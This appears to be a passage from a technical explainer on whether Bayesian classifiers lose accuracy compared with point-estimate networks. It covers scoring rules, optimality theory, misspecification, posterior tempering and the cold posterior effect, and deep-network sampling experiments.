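# The accuracy cost of Bayesian uncertainty in classification

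## The two kinds of classifier and how they are scored

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers compute a probability for each class and choose the most probable class. A point-estimate classifier, such as an ordinary neural network, computes these probabilities from one fitted setting of its parameters. A Bayesian classifier computes them from many settings, each plausible given the training data, and averages the resulting probabilities.

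People mostly use Bayesian classifiers for their probabilities. Ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident, which matters when a doctor or an engineer has to decide how far to trust an answer. Averaging over models should reduce this overconfidence, because models that agree on the training data may still disagree about a new input. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* and found that Bayesian networks were consistently better calibrated than ordinary ones, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The Bayesian networks' accuracy, the share of answers they got right, was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. When it is lower, the cause may be the averaging itself, the shortcuts that make averaging practical, or some other difference between the two systems that is unrelated to Bayesian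 methods.

### One fitted model

Write $w$ for all the parameters of a neural network. Given an input $x$, the network computes one score per class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These are the class probabilities $p(y \mid x, w)$. Training looks for the $w$ that minimises the cross-entropy loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

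which is large when the network gives the correct classes low probability. The search proceeds by gradient descent, and practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, to discourage overfitting.

This recipe has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses which parameter settings are plausible before any data arrive. Up to a constant, the weight-decay penalty equals minus the logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The setting that minimises loss plus penalty therefore has the highest density once prior and data are combined, and is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Similarly, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights corresponds to a Laplace prior, and no penalty corresponds to a flat prior. Arbel and colleagues nonetheless decline to call the MAP estimate Bayesian, because it involves no averaging.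 An ordinary network and a Bayesian one can thus share the same likelihood and prior, and differ only in how they make predictions.

### Averaging over the posterior

Bayes' rule combines the prior $p(w)$ with the likelihood of the training data $D$ to give the posterior, a distribution over parameter settings:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The Bayesian classifier keeps this whole distribution. For a new input $x^*$ it weights the prediction of every setting by that setting's posterior density and adds them all up, which gives the posterior predictive:

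$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters. The usual substitute is to draw $S$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior, or from something close to it, and take the plain average:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_s).$$

Averaging over sampled networks can change the predicted class or only the confidence in it. Suppose there are two classes, and three sampled networks give the first class probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60. The average is 0.83, so the Bayesian classifier predicts the first class, as each network does alone. If the probabilities are instead 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05, the average is 0.40, and the Bayesian classifier predicts the second class although two of its three networks predict the first. If the MAP estimate resembles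 one of those two, the point-estimate classifier predicts the first class, and one of the classifiers is wrong. Any difference in accuracy between the two classifiers has to come from inputs like this, where averaging changes the predicted class.

The other main Bayesian classifier, the Gaussian-process (GP) classifier, puts its prior directly on functions instead of on network weights. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) sets out the construction. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are and so determines how strongly the function's values at those inputs are correlated under the prior. The paper's kernel decays with the squared distance between inputs and has a separate length scale for each input dimension, so nearby inputs receive similar predictions and the classifier can ignore irrelevant dimensions. The function, called the latent function,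 can take any real value. *Gaussian Processes for Classification* (Ebden, 2008) describes prediction in two steps. The classifier first evaluates the latent function at the new input, then converts the result to the probability of one class with an S-shaped curve such as $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. Because the latent value is uncertain, the classifier averages this probability over the latent value's posterior. That posterior has an exact formula when the targets are real-valued with Gaussian noise, but not when they are class labels, so GP classifiers need approximations just as networks do.

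Four methods of approximating the average come up again and again:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates the motion of a particle through parameter space, steered by the gradient of the log posterior, and records its positions as samples that follow the true posterior if the simulation runs long enough.
- Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, typically Gaussians that treat every weight as independent, and adjusts the member of that family until it lies as close as possible to the posterior.
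- The Laplace approximation starts from the MAP estimate and fits a Gaussian around it, with a width that depends on how sharply the log posterior curves at that point.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately, and its prediction is the average of theirs.

*On Approximate Inference for Generalized Gaussian Process Models* (2013) lists sampling, variational and Laplace methods for GP classifiers too. It also lists expectation propagation, which builds a Gaussian approximation by refining the contribution of one data point at a time.

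These methods differ greatly in how closely they approximate the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most faithful but needs by far the most computation, since every step requires a gradient over the full training set. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation need much less, but they usually describe only the region around a single good solution, while the posterior of a network has many. Deep ensembles reach several solutions, but researchers disagree over whether they are Bayesian. Their inventors presented them as an alternative to Bayesian methods, and later writers have interpreted them as a very rough sample from the posterior. According to Arbel and colleagues, ensembles typically outperform more carefully derived Bayesian approximations, so an author who counts them as Bayesian will tend to find a smaller loss of accuracy than one who groups them with the non-Bayesian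 methods.

Practitioners also alter the posterior itself by raising it to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the posterior temperature. At $T = 1$ the Bayes posterior is unchanged. Lower values sharpen it, and as $T$ approaches zero it concentrates on the MAP estimate, so lowering the temperature moves the classifier from the Bayesian one toward the point-estimate one. Several groups have found that networks predict better with $T$ below 1, which is called the cold posterior effect. A classifier with $T = 0.1$ still averages, but it does not follow Bayes' rule for its stated prior and likelihood, so a reported accuracy for "the Bayesian network" is hard to interpret without the temperature.

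### Four scores

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct class the highest probability. Nothing else about the probabilities affects it.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average, over the test inputs, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It is the cross-entropy loss per example on new data, and lower is better. NLL penalizes a wrong answer more when the classifier is more confident in it, whereas accuracy counts all wrong answers equally. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer at 99.9% confidence leaves a probability of 0.001 for the true class, so its loss is $-\ln 0.001 = 6.91$. A wrong answer at 60% confidence leaves 0.4 for the true class, and its loss is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$.

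The Brier score for a test input is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. These sums are then averaged over inputs, and lower is again better. The confident mistake above scores 2.00 and the hesitant one 0.72. No single mistake can score more than 2, while NLL grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero. Some authors count only one of the two classes in a binary problem, which halves every figure, and some report the square root.

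Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at confidence alone. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time on the inputs where its top class has probability 0.7, and likewise at every other level. Huang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning*, give the standard way to measure the departure from this ideal. It divides the range of confidence into $M$ equal bins, sorts the $N$ test predictions into them, and computes

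$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, its gap is 0.1.

A low ECE is not evidence that a classifier is useful. Arbel and colleagues point out that a classifier that guesses at random, and gives each class its overall frequency as a probability, has a perfect ECE of zero. With ten equally common classes, it would be 10% confident every time and right 10% of the time. NLL and the Brier score avoid this problem because only the true class probabilities achieve the best expected score. But a classifier can improve either score by getting more answers right or by being less sure of its wrong ones,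 and readers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

The four scores can rank the same two classifiers differently. For example, on a two-class test with 100 inputs, classifier A might get 95 right with 99.9% confidence in each prediction, while classifier B gets 93 right with 93% confidence in each.

| Score | Classifier A | Classifier B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% | A |
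| NLL | 0.346 | 0.254 | B |
| Brier score | 0.100 | 0.130 | A |
| ECE | 0.049 | 0 | B |

Nearly all of A's NLL comes from its five mistakes, at 6.91 each. The Brier score limits the penalty for each mistake, so A's two extra correct answers are enough to give it the better score. A is the better choice for someone who needs an answer to every case and acts on it regardless of confidence. B's probabilities would be more useful in a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, though rescaling A's confidence after training might remove that advantage.

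### What a comparison holds fixed

The accuracy cost of a Bayesian classifier is the point-estimate classifier's accuracy minus the Bayesian classifier's, in percentage points. If A above were the point-estimate classifier and B the Bayesian one, the cost would be two points. A negative cost means the Bayesian classifier was more accurate.

Papers use such differences to answer two separate questions, often without specifying which. One is whether averaging loses accuracy when all else is equal. Answering it requires a matched comparison, in which both classifiers share the model, the data and the training recipe and differ only in averaging. The Laplace approximation comes closest to this, because a single training run produces both the MAP network and the centre of the Gaussian around it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is harder to match. It is usually compared with a network trained by stochastic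 gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The noise from these batches seems to act as a regulariser in its own right, so the two classifiers can differ in more than averaging even when they have the same architecture and prior.

The other question is whether the best Bayesian system trails the best system of any kind. This is what a buyer wants to know, and it can have a different answer. Averaging might raise accuracy in every matched pair while the record on some benchmark still belongs to a point-estimate network, simply because more people have spent more effort and money on networks of that type. In an unmatched comparison any of the following can differ along with the averaging:

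- The features. A GP classifier with a fixed kernel on raw pixels compares images by a rule that, apart from a few adjustable scales, its designer chose in advance. A convolutional network learns from the data which patterns to look for. A gap between them may owe little to Bayesian inference.
- Data augmentation, the practice of adding shifted, rotated or otherwise distorted copies of the training images. It is standard for large image networks, but some Bayesian studies leave it out because it interacts with the posterior in ways that are difficult to untangle.
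- Tuning effort. Accurate variational inference for deep networks often takes tedious adjustment of settings, so a small tuning budget may hurt it more than it hurts plain gradient descent.
- Compute. The ImageNet collection of 1.3 million training photographs is missing from most papers on Bayesian networks because of the expense, and their authors work with sets such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small ones. The imbalance can also run the other way: an ensemble of ten networks costs ten times as much to train as the single network beside it in the table.
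- The metric used to pick settings. A researcher who chooses the learning rate by accuracy on held-out data may end up with a different classifier from one who chooses it by NLL.

Even a careful comparison rarely matches the methods in every respect. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate Bayesian methods with an ordinary network on three image collections. They used the same architecture for every method on a given collection, used no augmentation, and gave the ordinary network weight decay so that it would approximate the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior. The methods were therefore nearly matched, but the tuning was less even. One variational method had 18 combinations of learning rate, schedule and batch size to choose from, while the Laplace approximation had eight. Cheng and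 colleagues also chose all settings by validation accuracy, which they acknowledge may favour accuracy over the scores that depend on confidence. They attribute a spike in the Laplace approximation's NLL to this choice.

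## What theory predicts about accuracy

If the prior and likelihood are correct and the averaging is exact, a Bayesian classifier makes the fewest errors, on average, of any classifier trained on the same data. If it is less accurate on average than a point-estimate classifier, at least one of these conditions has failed. However, several of the failures that theorists have studied reduce the point-estimate classifier's accuracy just as much, so they cannot explain the gap.

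### The optimality argument

Take a fixed training set $D$ and a new input $x^*$. Assume that the true parameter setting is a random draw from the prior, and that the labels follow the likelihood. The posterior predictive $p(y^* = k \mid x^*, D)$ is then the actual probability that the label is $k$, given everything the classifier has to go on. A classifier that answers $k$ is wrong whenever the label is something else, so

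$$P(\text{error} \mid x^*, D, \text{answer } k) = 1 - p(y^* = k \mid x^*, D).$$

The Bayesian classifier picks the class with the largest posterior predictive probability, which minimizes the probability of error for the given input and training set. Because this is true for every input and training set, it is also true on average over all of them. Any other procedure for turning data into answers, including training a network by gradient descent, therefore has an expected error at least as high.

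Lecture notes from the University of Auckland give an example with three hypotheses, whose posterior probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable (MAP) hypothesis labels a new input positive, and the other two label it negative. The probability of a positive is therefore 0.4, so the Bayesian answer is negative. On inputs like this one, the MAP answer is wrong 60% of the time and the Bayesian answer 40% of the time, which makes the Bayesian answer 20 percentage points more accurate.

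The theorem's guarantee holds on average over the hypotheses that might be true, so a point-estimate classifier can still be more accurate on a single dataset. Under the model, the MAP hypothesis is true in 40% of cases, and in those cases the MAP answer is right and the Bayesian answer is wrong.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a low error. Arbel and colleagues define the Bayes risk as the lowest error that any predictor could achieve. Reaching it generally requires knowing the distribution that generated the data. A Bayesian classifier has only a finite sample from that distribution, so it will usually do worse.

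Under the same conditions, the posterior predictive is also optimal for NLL, because it equals the actual class probabilities given the data. So there is no trade-off between accuracy and good probabilities when the model is correct and the averaging is exact.

### When the prior is wrong

An independent Gaussian prior is unrealistic for the weights of a useful network, but this matters little in a small model with plenty of data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows. According to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), Bayesian methods in this classical setting eventually match the best non-Bayesian estimator, which would bring the accuracy cost to zero.

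Neural networks are far from that setting, since they often have more parameters than training examples. When the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, the maximum-likelihood and Bayesian estimators can perform differently even in the limit of infinite data, so theorists have to compute the performance of each separately. A bad prior could therefore reduce accuracy even in a network trained on a large dataset.

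### When the likelihood is wrong

Jewson defines a model as misspecified when no parameter setting reproduces the distribution that generated the data. More data generally does not fix this.

A toy model with two settings shows how a Bayesian classifier can give poor probabilities without losing accuracy. The first setting gives every input a 0.9 probability of belonging to class A, and the second gives 0.1. In truth, 60% of inputs belong to A. If the settings start with equal odds, each A in the training data multiplies the odds on the first setting by nine, and each B divides them by nine. After 60 As and 40 Bs, the odds are $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$ to one. The Bayesian classifier then gives A a probability of 0.9 on every new input, and its expected NLL is 0.98. A mixture with weight 0.625 on the first setting would give A its true probability of 0.6 and reduce the expected NLL to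 0.67. But the Bayesian classifier, the MAP estimate and the better mixture all predict A for every input, so all are 60% accurate.

The collapse onto one setting is general. The Bayes posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\Bigr] + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr),$$

where the second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. As $n$ grows this term vanishes, and in regular models the minimiser piles up on the single setting with the lowest expected loss. But the classifier's NLL depends on the averaged prediction, and Jensen's inequality gives only a bound:

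$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\,[p(y \mid x, w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\,[-\log p(y \mid x, w)].$$

*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) proves that minimising the right-hand side in expectation also minimises the left-hand side only if no mixture predicts better than the best single setting. A correct model meets this condition. In a misspecified model, as in the toy example, some mixture may predict better, but the Bayes posterior will not produce it.

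*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring the averaged prediction directly. The resulting posterior collapses to one setting when the model is correct and otherwise stays spread out. In the toy example, it would settle on the weights 0.625 and 0.375. *PAC$^m$-Bayes* (2020) made a related change, replacing the average log-likelihood with the log of the average likelihood. This brought the predictive distribution closer to the truth with the same data, model family and optimiser. These improvements are in scores such as NLL and may not raise accuracy.

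Misspecification also does little to explain why a Bayesian classifier would be less accurate than a point-estimate one. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the best single parameter setting, which is also the target of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The two classifiers should then make nearly the same predictions, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

Grünwald and Langford constructed an extreme case of this shared failure in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. It has one good classifier, which errs on 20% of inputs, and infinitely many bad ones, which err on about 36%. The bad ones are always right on easy inputs and right half the time on hard ones. Because there are infinitely many, some bad classifier gets every training example right by luck, however large the training set. A prior with heavy enough tails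 gives this classifier more posterior weight than the good one. The likelihood is misspecified because it assumes the best classifier errs at the same rate on every input.

In this construction, the Bayesian classifier's error stays about 16 points above the best achievable, however much data it is given. The MAP classifier fails in the same way, so averaging does not cause the failure, and the Bayesian classifier loses no accuracy relative to MAP. It loses 16 points relative to a different point-estimate rule, which minimises a bound on the error rate and converges to the best achievable error. The problem is contrived, so 16 points is not an estimate for real networks, but the example shows that the measured loss in accuracy can depend entirely on which classifier is used for comparison.

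Part of the problem is that the posterior weights parameter settings by likelihood, while accuracy depends only on the number of errors. Jewson describes how Jiang and Tanner (2008) addressed this by replacing the log-likelihood in logistic regression with the misclassification error, which they proved improves prediction under misspecification. A network trained on cross-entropy isn't trained directly on misclassification error either, but its designers partly make up for this when they choose the learning rate or the penalty by validation accuracy.

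### Tempering the posterior

The most common repair for a misspecified likelihood is to raise it to a power $\alpha$. Powers below 1 weaken the influence of the data and widen the posterior, and powers above 1 narrow it. Tempering the posterior is similar, with $1/T$ in place of $\alpha$, but it also raises the prior to that power. Cheng and colleagues note that $T = 1$ should be right if the model is well specified and inference is exact, so the cold posterior effect is a sign that at least one of these conditions has failed. Jewson reports that statisticians have mostly studied powers below 1, to guard against overconfidence. Neural-network researchers tend to temper in the opposite direction, using cold posteriors, which are narrower than the Bayes posterior.

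With enough data, the choice of power may not matter. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that for any fixed range of powers, the tempered predictions converge to those of the point estimate, whether or not the model is correct. In their simplest simulation, they fitted a normal distribution to 1,000 datasets with powers from 0.01 to 100. The distance between the predictions and the truth barely changed once the power exceeded a threshold, which fell as the sample grew.

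With small samples, a Bayesian prediction can have a much better NLL than a maximum-likelihood one without being more accurate. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it three times. The probability of getting no heads is 0.064. In that case, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives heads a probability of zero, so its expected NLL on the next toss is infinite. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.2, which keeps the expected NLL finite. Both still predict tails, so their accuracy on the next toss is the same.

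The convergence proof requires the posterior to concentrate around one setting of the weights. McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks never meet the proof's assumptions, since many weight settings compute the same function. They suspect a connection with the cold posterior effect, but their theorem does not establish one.

More recent work shows that the best power depends on the score used to choose it. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a linear regression with three inputs and, in the misspecified version, left one of them out of the model. They chose $\alpha$ by several standard methods on samples of 100, 1,000 and 5,000. When they picked the power that gave held-out points the highest predictive density, it shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so the posterior hardly narrowed as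 data accumulated. Probably the missing input made the data noisier than the model allowed, and the wide posterior compensated for the extra noise. When they scored only the squared error of the point prediction, which ignores the spread, the chosen power approached a constant.

Ray and colleagues also proved that the posterior mean stays equivalent to the maximum-likelihood estimate as long as the power $\alpha$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\alpha$ shrinks faster, the centre of the posterior can move toward the prior, which changes the point predictions as well as the confidence. Their examples are regressions, but in classification, tuning $\alpha$ for NLL seems likely to conflict with tuning it for accuracy in the same way.

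In other problems, sharpening the posterior helps. *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a physical model whose ordinary posterior underfitted measurements of an expansion coefficient. A posterior at temperature 0.24 followed them more closely. So misspecification alone does not determine whether a wider or narrower posterior will predict better.

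### When averaging can change the label

The optimality argument also assumes exact averaging. Some approximations behave so simply that they cannot gain or lose any accuracy at all.

Consider a two-class classifier with a latent value $f$ at the new input. In a probit model the probability of class 1 is $\Phi(f)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Equivalently, the label is class 1 whenever $f$ plus standard normal noise is positive. If the posterior for $f$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, then $f$ plus the noise is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $1 + s^2$, and so

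$$p(y^* = 1 \mid x^*, D) = \int \Phi(f)\, \mathcal{N}(f \mid m, s^2)\, df = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right).$$

*Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) uses this formula for GP classifiers. With $m = 1$, the probability of class 1 is 0.84 when $s^2 = 0$ and 0.69 when $s^2 = 3$. More variance moves the probability closer to 0.5 but never past it, so the sign of $m$ alone decides the label. The same is true of the logistic curve because it is symmetric.

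The Laplace approximation for a GP classifier is centred on the MAP estimate, so $m$ is the latent value that the MAP estimate gives. Every label therefore stays the same, and accuracy does not change. The same is true of a network with a Gaussian posterior over only its last layer, centred on the trained weights. If a paper reports that such a classifier matched its MAP network on a two-class task, the match follows from the algebra and is not evidence about Bayesian averaging in general. A Gaussian over all of a network's weights may change some labels, because the outputs are not linear in the weights.

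Exact averaging can give a different label from the MAP estimate even in a two-class GP. Kuss and Rasmussen explain that each training label takes probability away from latent values of the wrong sign, which skews the posterior. The posterior's peak stays near zero while its mean moves away, and the two can be far apart in high dimensions. The Laplace approximation is centred on the peak, so its predictions are underconfident.

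With three or more classes the guarantee no longer holds, and averaging can change the predicted label. Suppose the MAP scores are 0.1, 0 and 0, so the first class has the highest probability, 0.36. If the second score has a standard deviation of 2.8 and the others are known exactly, averaging the softmax gives the second class about 0.41 and the first about 0.31. A common approximation, given in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), divides each MAP score by a factor that grows with that score's variance and then applies the softmax. In this example it keeps the first class as the prediction, because the uncertain score is zero and dividing it has no effect. In other cases the approximation can change a label that the exact average would keep.

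Averaging separate solutions that predict different classes can also change a two-class label. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) approximates the class probability of a Bayesian network as a weighted sum of probit terms, one for each setting of the hidden layers. If every term gives the same class the higher probability, so does the sum. Otherwise, a confident minority can outweigh a less confident majority. For example, if three sampled networks give class A probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05, the average is 0.36, so the Bayesian classifier predicts B.

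If the model is right, B is the better answer and will be correct 64% of the time. But if the label turns out to be A, the average has an NLL of 1.03, while the three networks taken separately have a mean NLL of 1.45. Averaging therefore improves the NLL but gives the wrong answer, whereas a network picked at random would have a two-thirds chance of being correct.

*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves that adding exchangeable models to an ensemble never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex, as NLL is. This guarantee does not cover classification error, which is not convex. As an ensemble grows, its error on an input eventually falls if the limiting average prediction ranks the true class first, and rises if it ranks a wrong class first. Averaging can therefore improve NLL across a test set while lowering accuracy, if a confident minority of models is wrong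 often enough.

### A model that theorists can solve

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, calculated how much averaging matters in a simplified neural network. Their random features model has two layers, but only the second is trained, and the first keeps its random initial weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the two-class labels come from a noisy logistic rule. Clarté and colleagues derived the error and calibration in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features grow together in fixed ratios.

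The baseline is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which averages using the true prior and noise level. No practitioner would know these, but using them gives the lowest error achievable from the data. The labels are so noisy that even someone who knew the true class probabilities would be wrong on 33.2% of inputs.

One practical classifier used a point estimate with a penalty on large weights, and the other was Bayesian with the corresponding Gaussian prior. The strength of the penalty had to be chosen using classification error, the loss on new data, or the evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior.

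| Penalty chosen by | Classifier | Test error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | Point-estimate | Lowest of the four | Too high |
| Classification error | Bayesian | Within about 0.00001 of the point-estimate's | Too high |
| Loss on new data | Point-estimate | Slightly higher | From too high to too low as features are added |
| Evidence | Bayesian | Very close to the point-estimate's with the loss-based penalty | Nearly calibrated |

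With the same penalty, averaging changed the error by about a thousandth of a percentage point, far less than the choice of penalty did. Clarté and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, because the penalty that gave the lowest error also made both classifiers overconfident. If a study compared the most accurate point-estimate classifier with the evidence-tuned Bayesian one, the Bayesian classifier would be somewhat less accurate but better calibrated. Most of the difference in accuracy would come from the penalty, though readers could easily attribute both differences to averaging.

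The Laplace approximation had exactly the same error as the MAP classifier, as the two-class formula implies, and was always less confident. The lower confidence helped when the MAP classifier was overconfident and hurt when it was already well calibrated. In this model, it worked better to take the most accurate point-estimate classifier and rescale its confidence after training.

The main limitation, which Clarté and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model does not learn features. Its first layer is fixed, so the posterior over the second has a single peak. In a fully trained network, sampled solutions have different hidden layers and can assign different labels to the same input with high confidence. Averaging them can therefore change more labels, correctly or incorrectly, so the difference in error may not be as small in deep networks.

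## Experiments that sample the network posterior with great care

Testing whether averaging matters more in a deep network than in the random features model requires experiments that sample the posterior accurately enough to rule out the sampler as the cause of a bad result. Two groups tried this with much the same networks and data and reached opposite conclusions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that the Bayes posterior was less accurate than a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reported that it was more accurate than both a single network and a deep ensemble of 50 networks. Data augmentation seems to account for most of the disagreement, at least on images.

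### Sampling with noisy gradients

Wenzel and colleagues studied two networks. ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10. A CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional layers with a recurrent layer that processes words in order, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Every weight had an independent standard Gaussian prior.

Their sampler treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle with momentum $m$. The particle moves over a landscape whose height is $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$, so low ground means high posterior density. In its simplest form, each step updates

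$$m \leftarrow (1 - h\gamma)\,m - h\,\nabla \tilde U(w) + \sqrt{2\gamma h T}\,\varepsilon, \qquad w \leftarrow w + h\,m,$$

where $h$ is the step size, $\gamma$ the friction, $\varepsilon$ fresh Gaussian noise and $\nabla \tilde U$ a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. The gradient pulls the particle downhill and the noise keeps it from settling. At $T = 0$ the noise disappears and the procedure is ordinary SGD with momentum. At $T = 1$ the positions follow the Bayes posterior, apart from errors due to the batches and the finite steps. To reduce those errors, Wenzel and colleagues rescaled the steps layer by layer and shrank the step size to zero in repeated cycles, keeping one network from the end of each cycle. On CIFAR-10 this took 1,500 passes through the data (epochs) and gave 27 networks to average.

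At $T = 1$ the average was 88.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, 4.0 points below the 92.22% of a single SGD network. Cooling the posterior below about $T = 0.1$ improved both accuracy and NLL, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the ensemble beat the SGD network. On IMDB, accuracy at $T = 1$ was 82.0%, and the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2.

The comparison was not quite matched. The SGD network on CIFAR-10 followed a public recipe that its designers had tuned for accuracy, with a weight penalty at least a hundred times stronger than the one the standard Gaussian prior implies for 50,000 images. On IMDB the SGD network used the same prior, but Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test accuracy from any epoch, which somewhat overstates its performance.

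The effect was not new. Wenzel and colleagues reviewed earlier papers on Bayesian networks and found temperatures below 1 in many of them, in one case because of a coding mistake. They knew of no published work in which a deep Bayesian network performed well at $T = 1$.

### The causes they tested

A best temperature below 1 points to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling, so Wenzel and colleagues examined all three.

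They first checked the sampler. In an accurate simulation the momentum follows a known Gaussian distribution, so measuring it shows whether the simulated particle is too hot or too cold. For the ResNet, 2 of 132 measurements fell outside the range that should contain 99% of them, about as many as chance predicts, compared with 51 without the two refinements. This is good evidence that the sampler followed the intended dynamics, but it can't show that the particle visited every important region of the posterior.

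A second check used data for which $T = 1$ had to be best by construction. Wenzel and colleagues drew a small network at random from its prior and used it to label random inputs, 100 for training and 10,000 for testing. They then sampled the posteriors of similar small networks, with one to three layers of ten units, using both their own stochastic-gradient sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The two samplers agreed closely, and both did best at $T = 1$. So the stochastic-gradient sampler doesn't always produce a cold posterior effect. Concluding that it is equally accurate on a 20-layer network would require extrapolating from these small ones.

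Temperatures below 1 remained best at every batch size they tried, so noise from small batches did not explain the result. The size of the ensemble did not explain it either. Extrapolating to infinitely many networks at $T = 1$ lowered the NLL on CIFAR-10 only from 0.358 to 0.341, and colder posteriors still did better. They also ran SGD, switched to the sampler for 500 epochs, and switched back. SGD recovered its former accuracy, so the sampler had not destroyed some advantage of SGD's starting point.

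The likelihood was harder to rule out as the reason cooling helped. The ResNet used data augmentation and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the other images in the batch. Neither fits the assumption that each label depends only on its own image and the weights. When Wenzel and colleagues removed augmentation and switched to filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately, accuracy was 87.1% at $T = 1$ and 87.8% at the best temperature, about 0.02. The NLL was almost the same at both temperatures. They called the experiment slightly inconclusive and pointed out that the IMDB network had used neither technique. In hindsight it was the most informative result in the paper, because most of the benefit of cooling had disappeared.

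That left the prior, which they came to see as the most likely cause. A ResNet with weights drawn from the standard Gaussian prior gives high probability to the same few classes for every image in CIFAR-10, which doesn't reflect anyone's beliefs about the images. Scaling each layer's prior by its number of inputs did not fix this. The cold posterior effect also grew as they made simple networks deeper or wider, as it might if a bad prior did more harm in larger models. But the results on smaller training sets were mixed. As the training set shrank, the Bayes posterior got worse faster than SGD on IMDB, while on CIFAR-10 it got worse gradually and SGD's NLL rose sharply.

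### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at full scale

Izmailov and colleagues tried to remove the doubts about sampling as far as their computing budget allowed. They used HMC, which has no batch noise and corrects for the finite step size by accepting or rejecting the position at the end of each trajectory. They ran it on 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning, and used 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images because that number divides evenly among the processors. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour. They ran three chains, each with 50 discarded samples and 240 kept ones, which took as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD, compared with 500 epochs for their SGD baseline.

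Izmailov and colleagues used no augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation. Their baselines used the same architecture and images. They tuned the prior variance for HMC and the weight penalty for SGD separately, by validation accuracy, and the resulting settings were within a factor of two of each other. This is about as close to a matched comparison as anyone has managed with HMC on a modern network.

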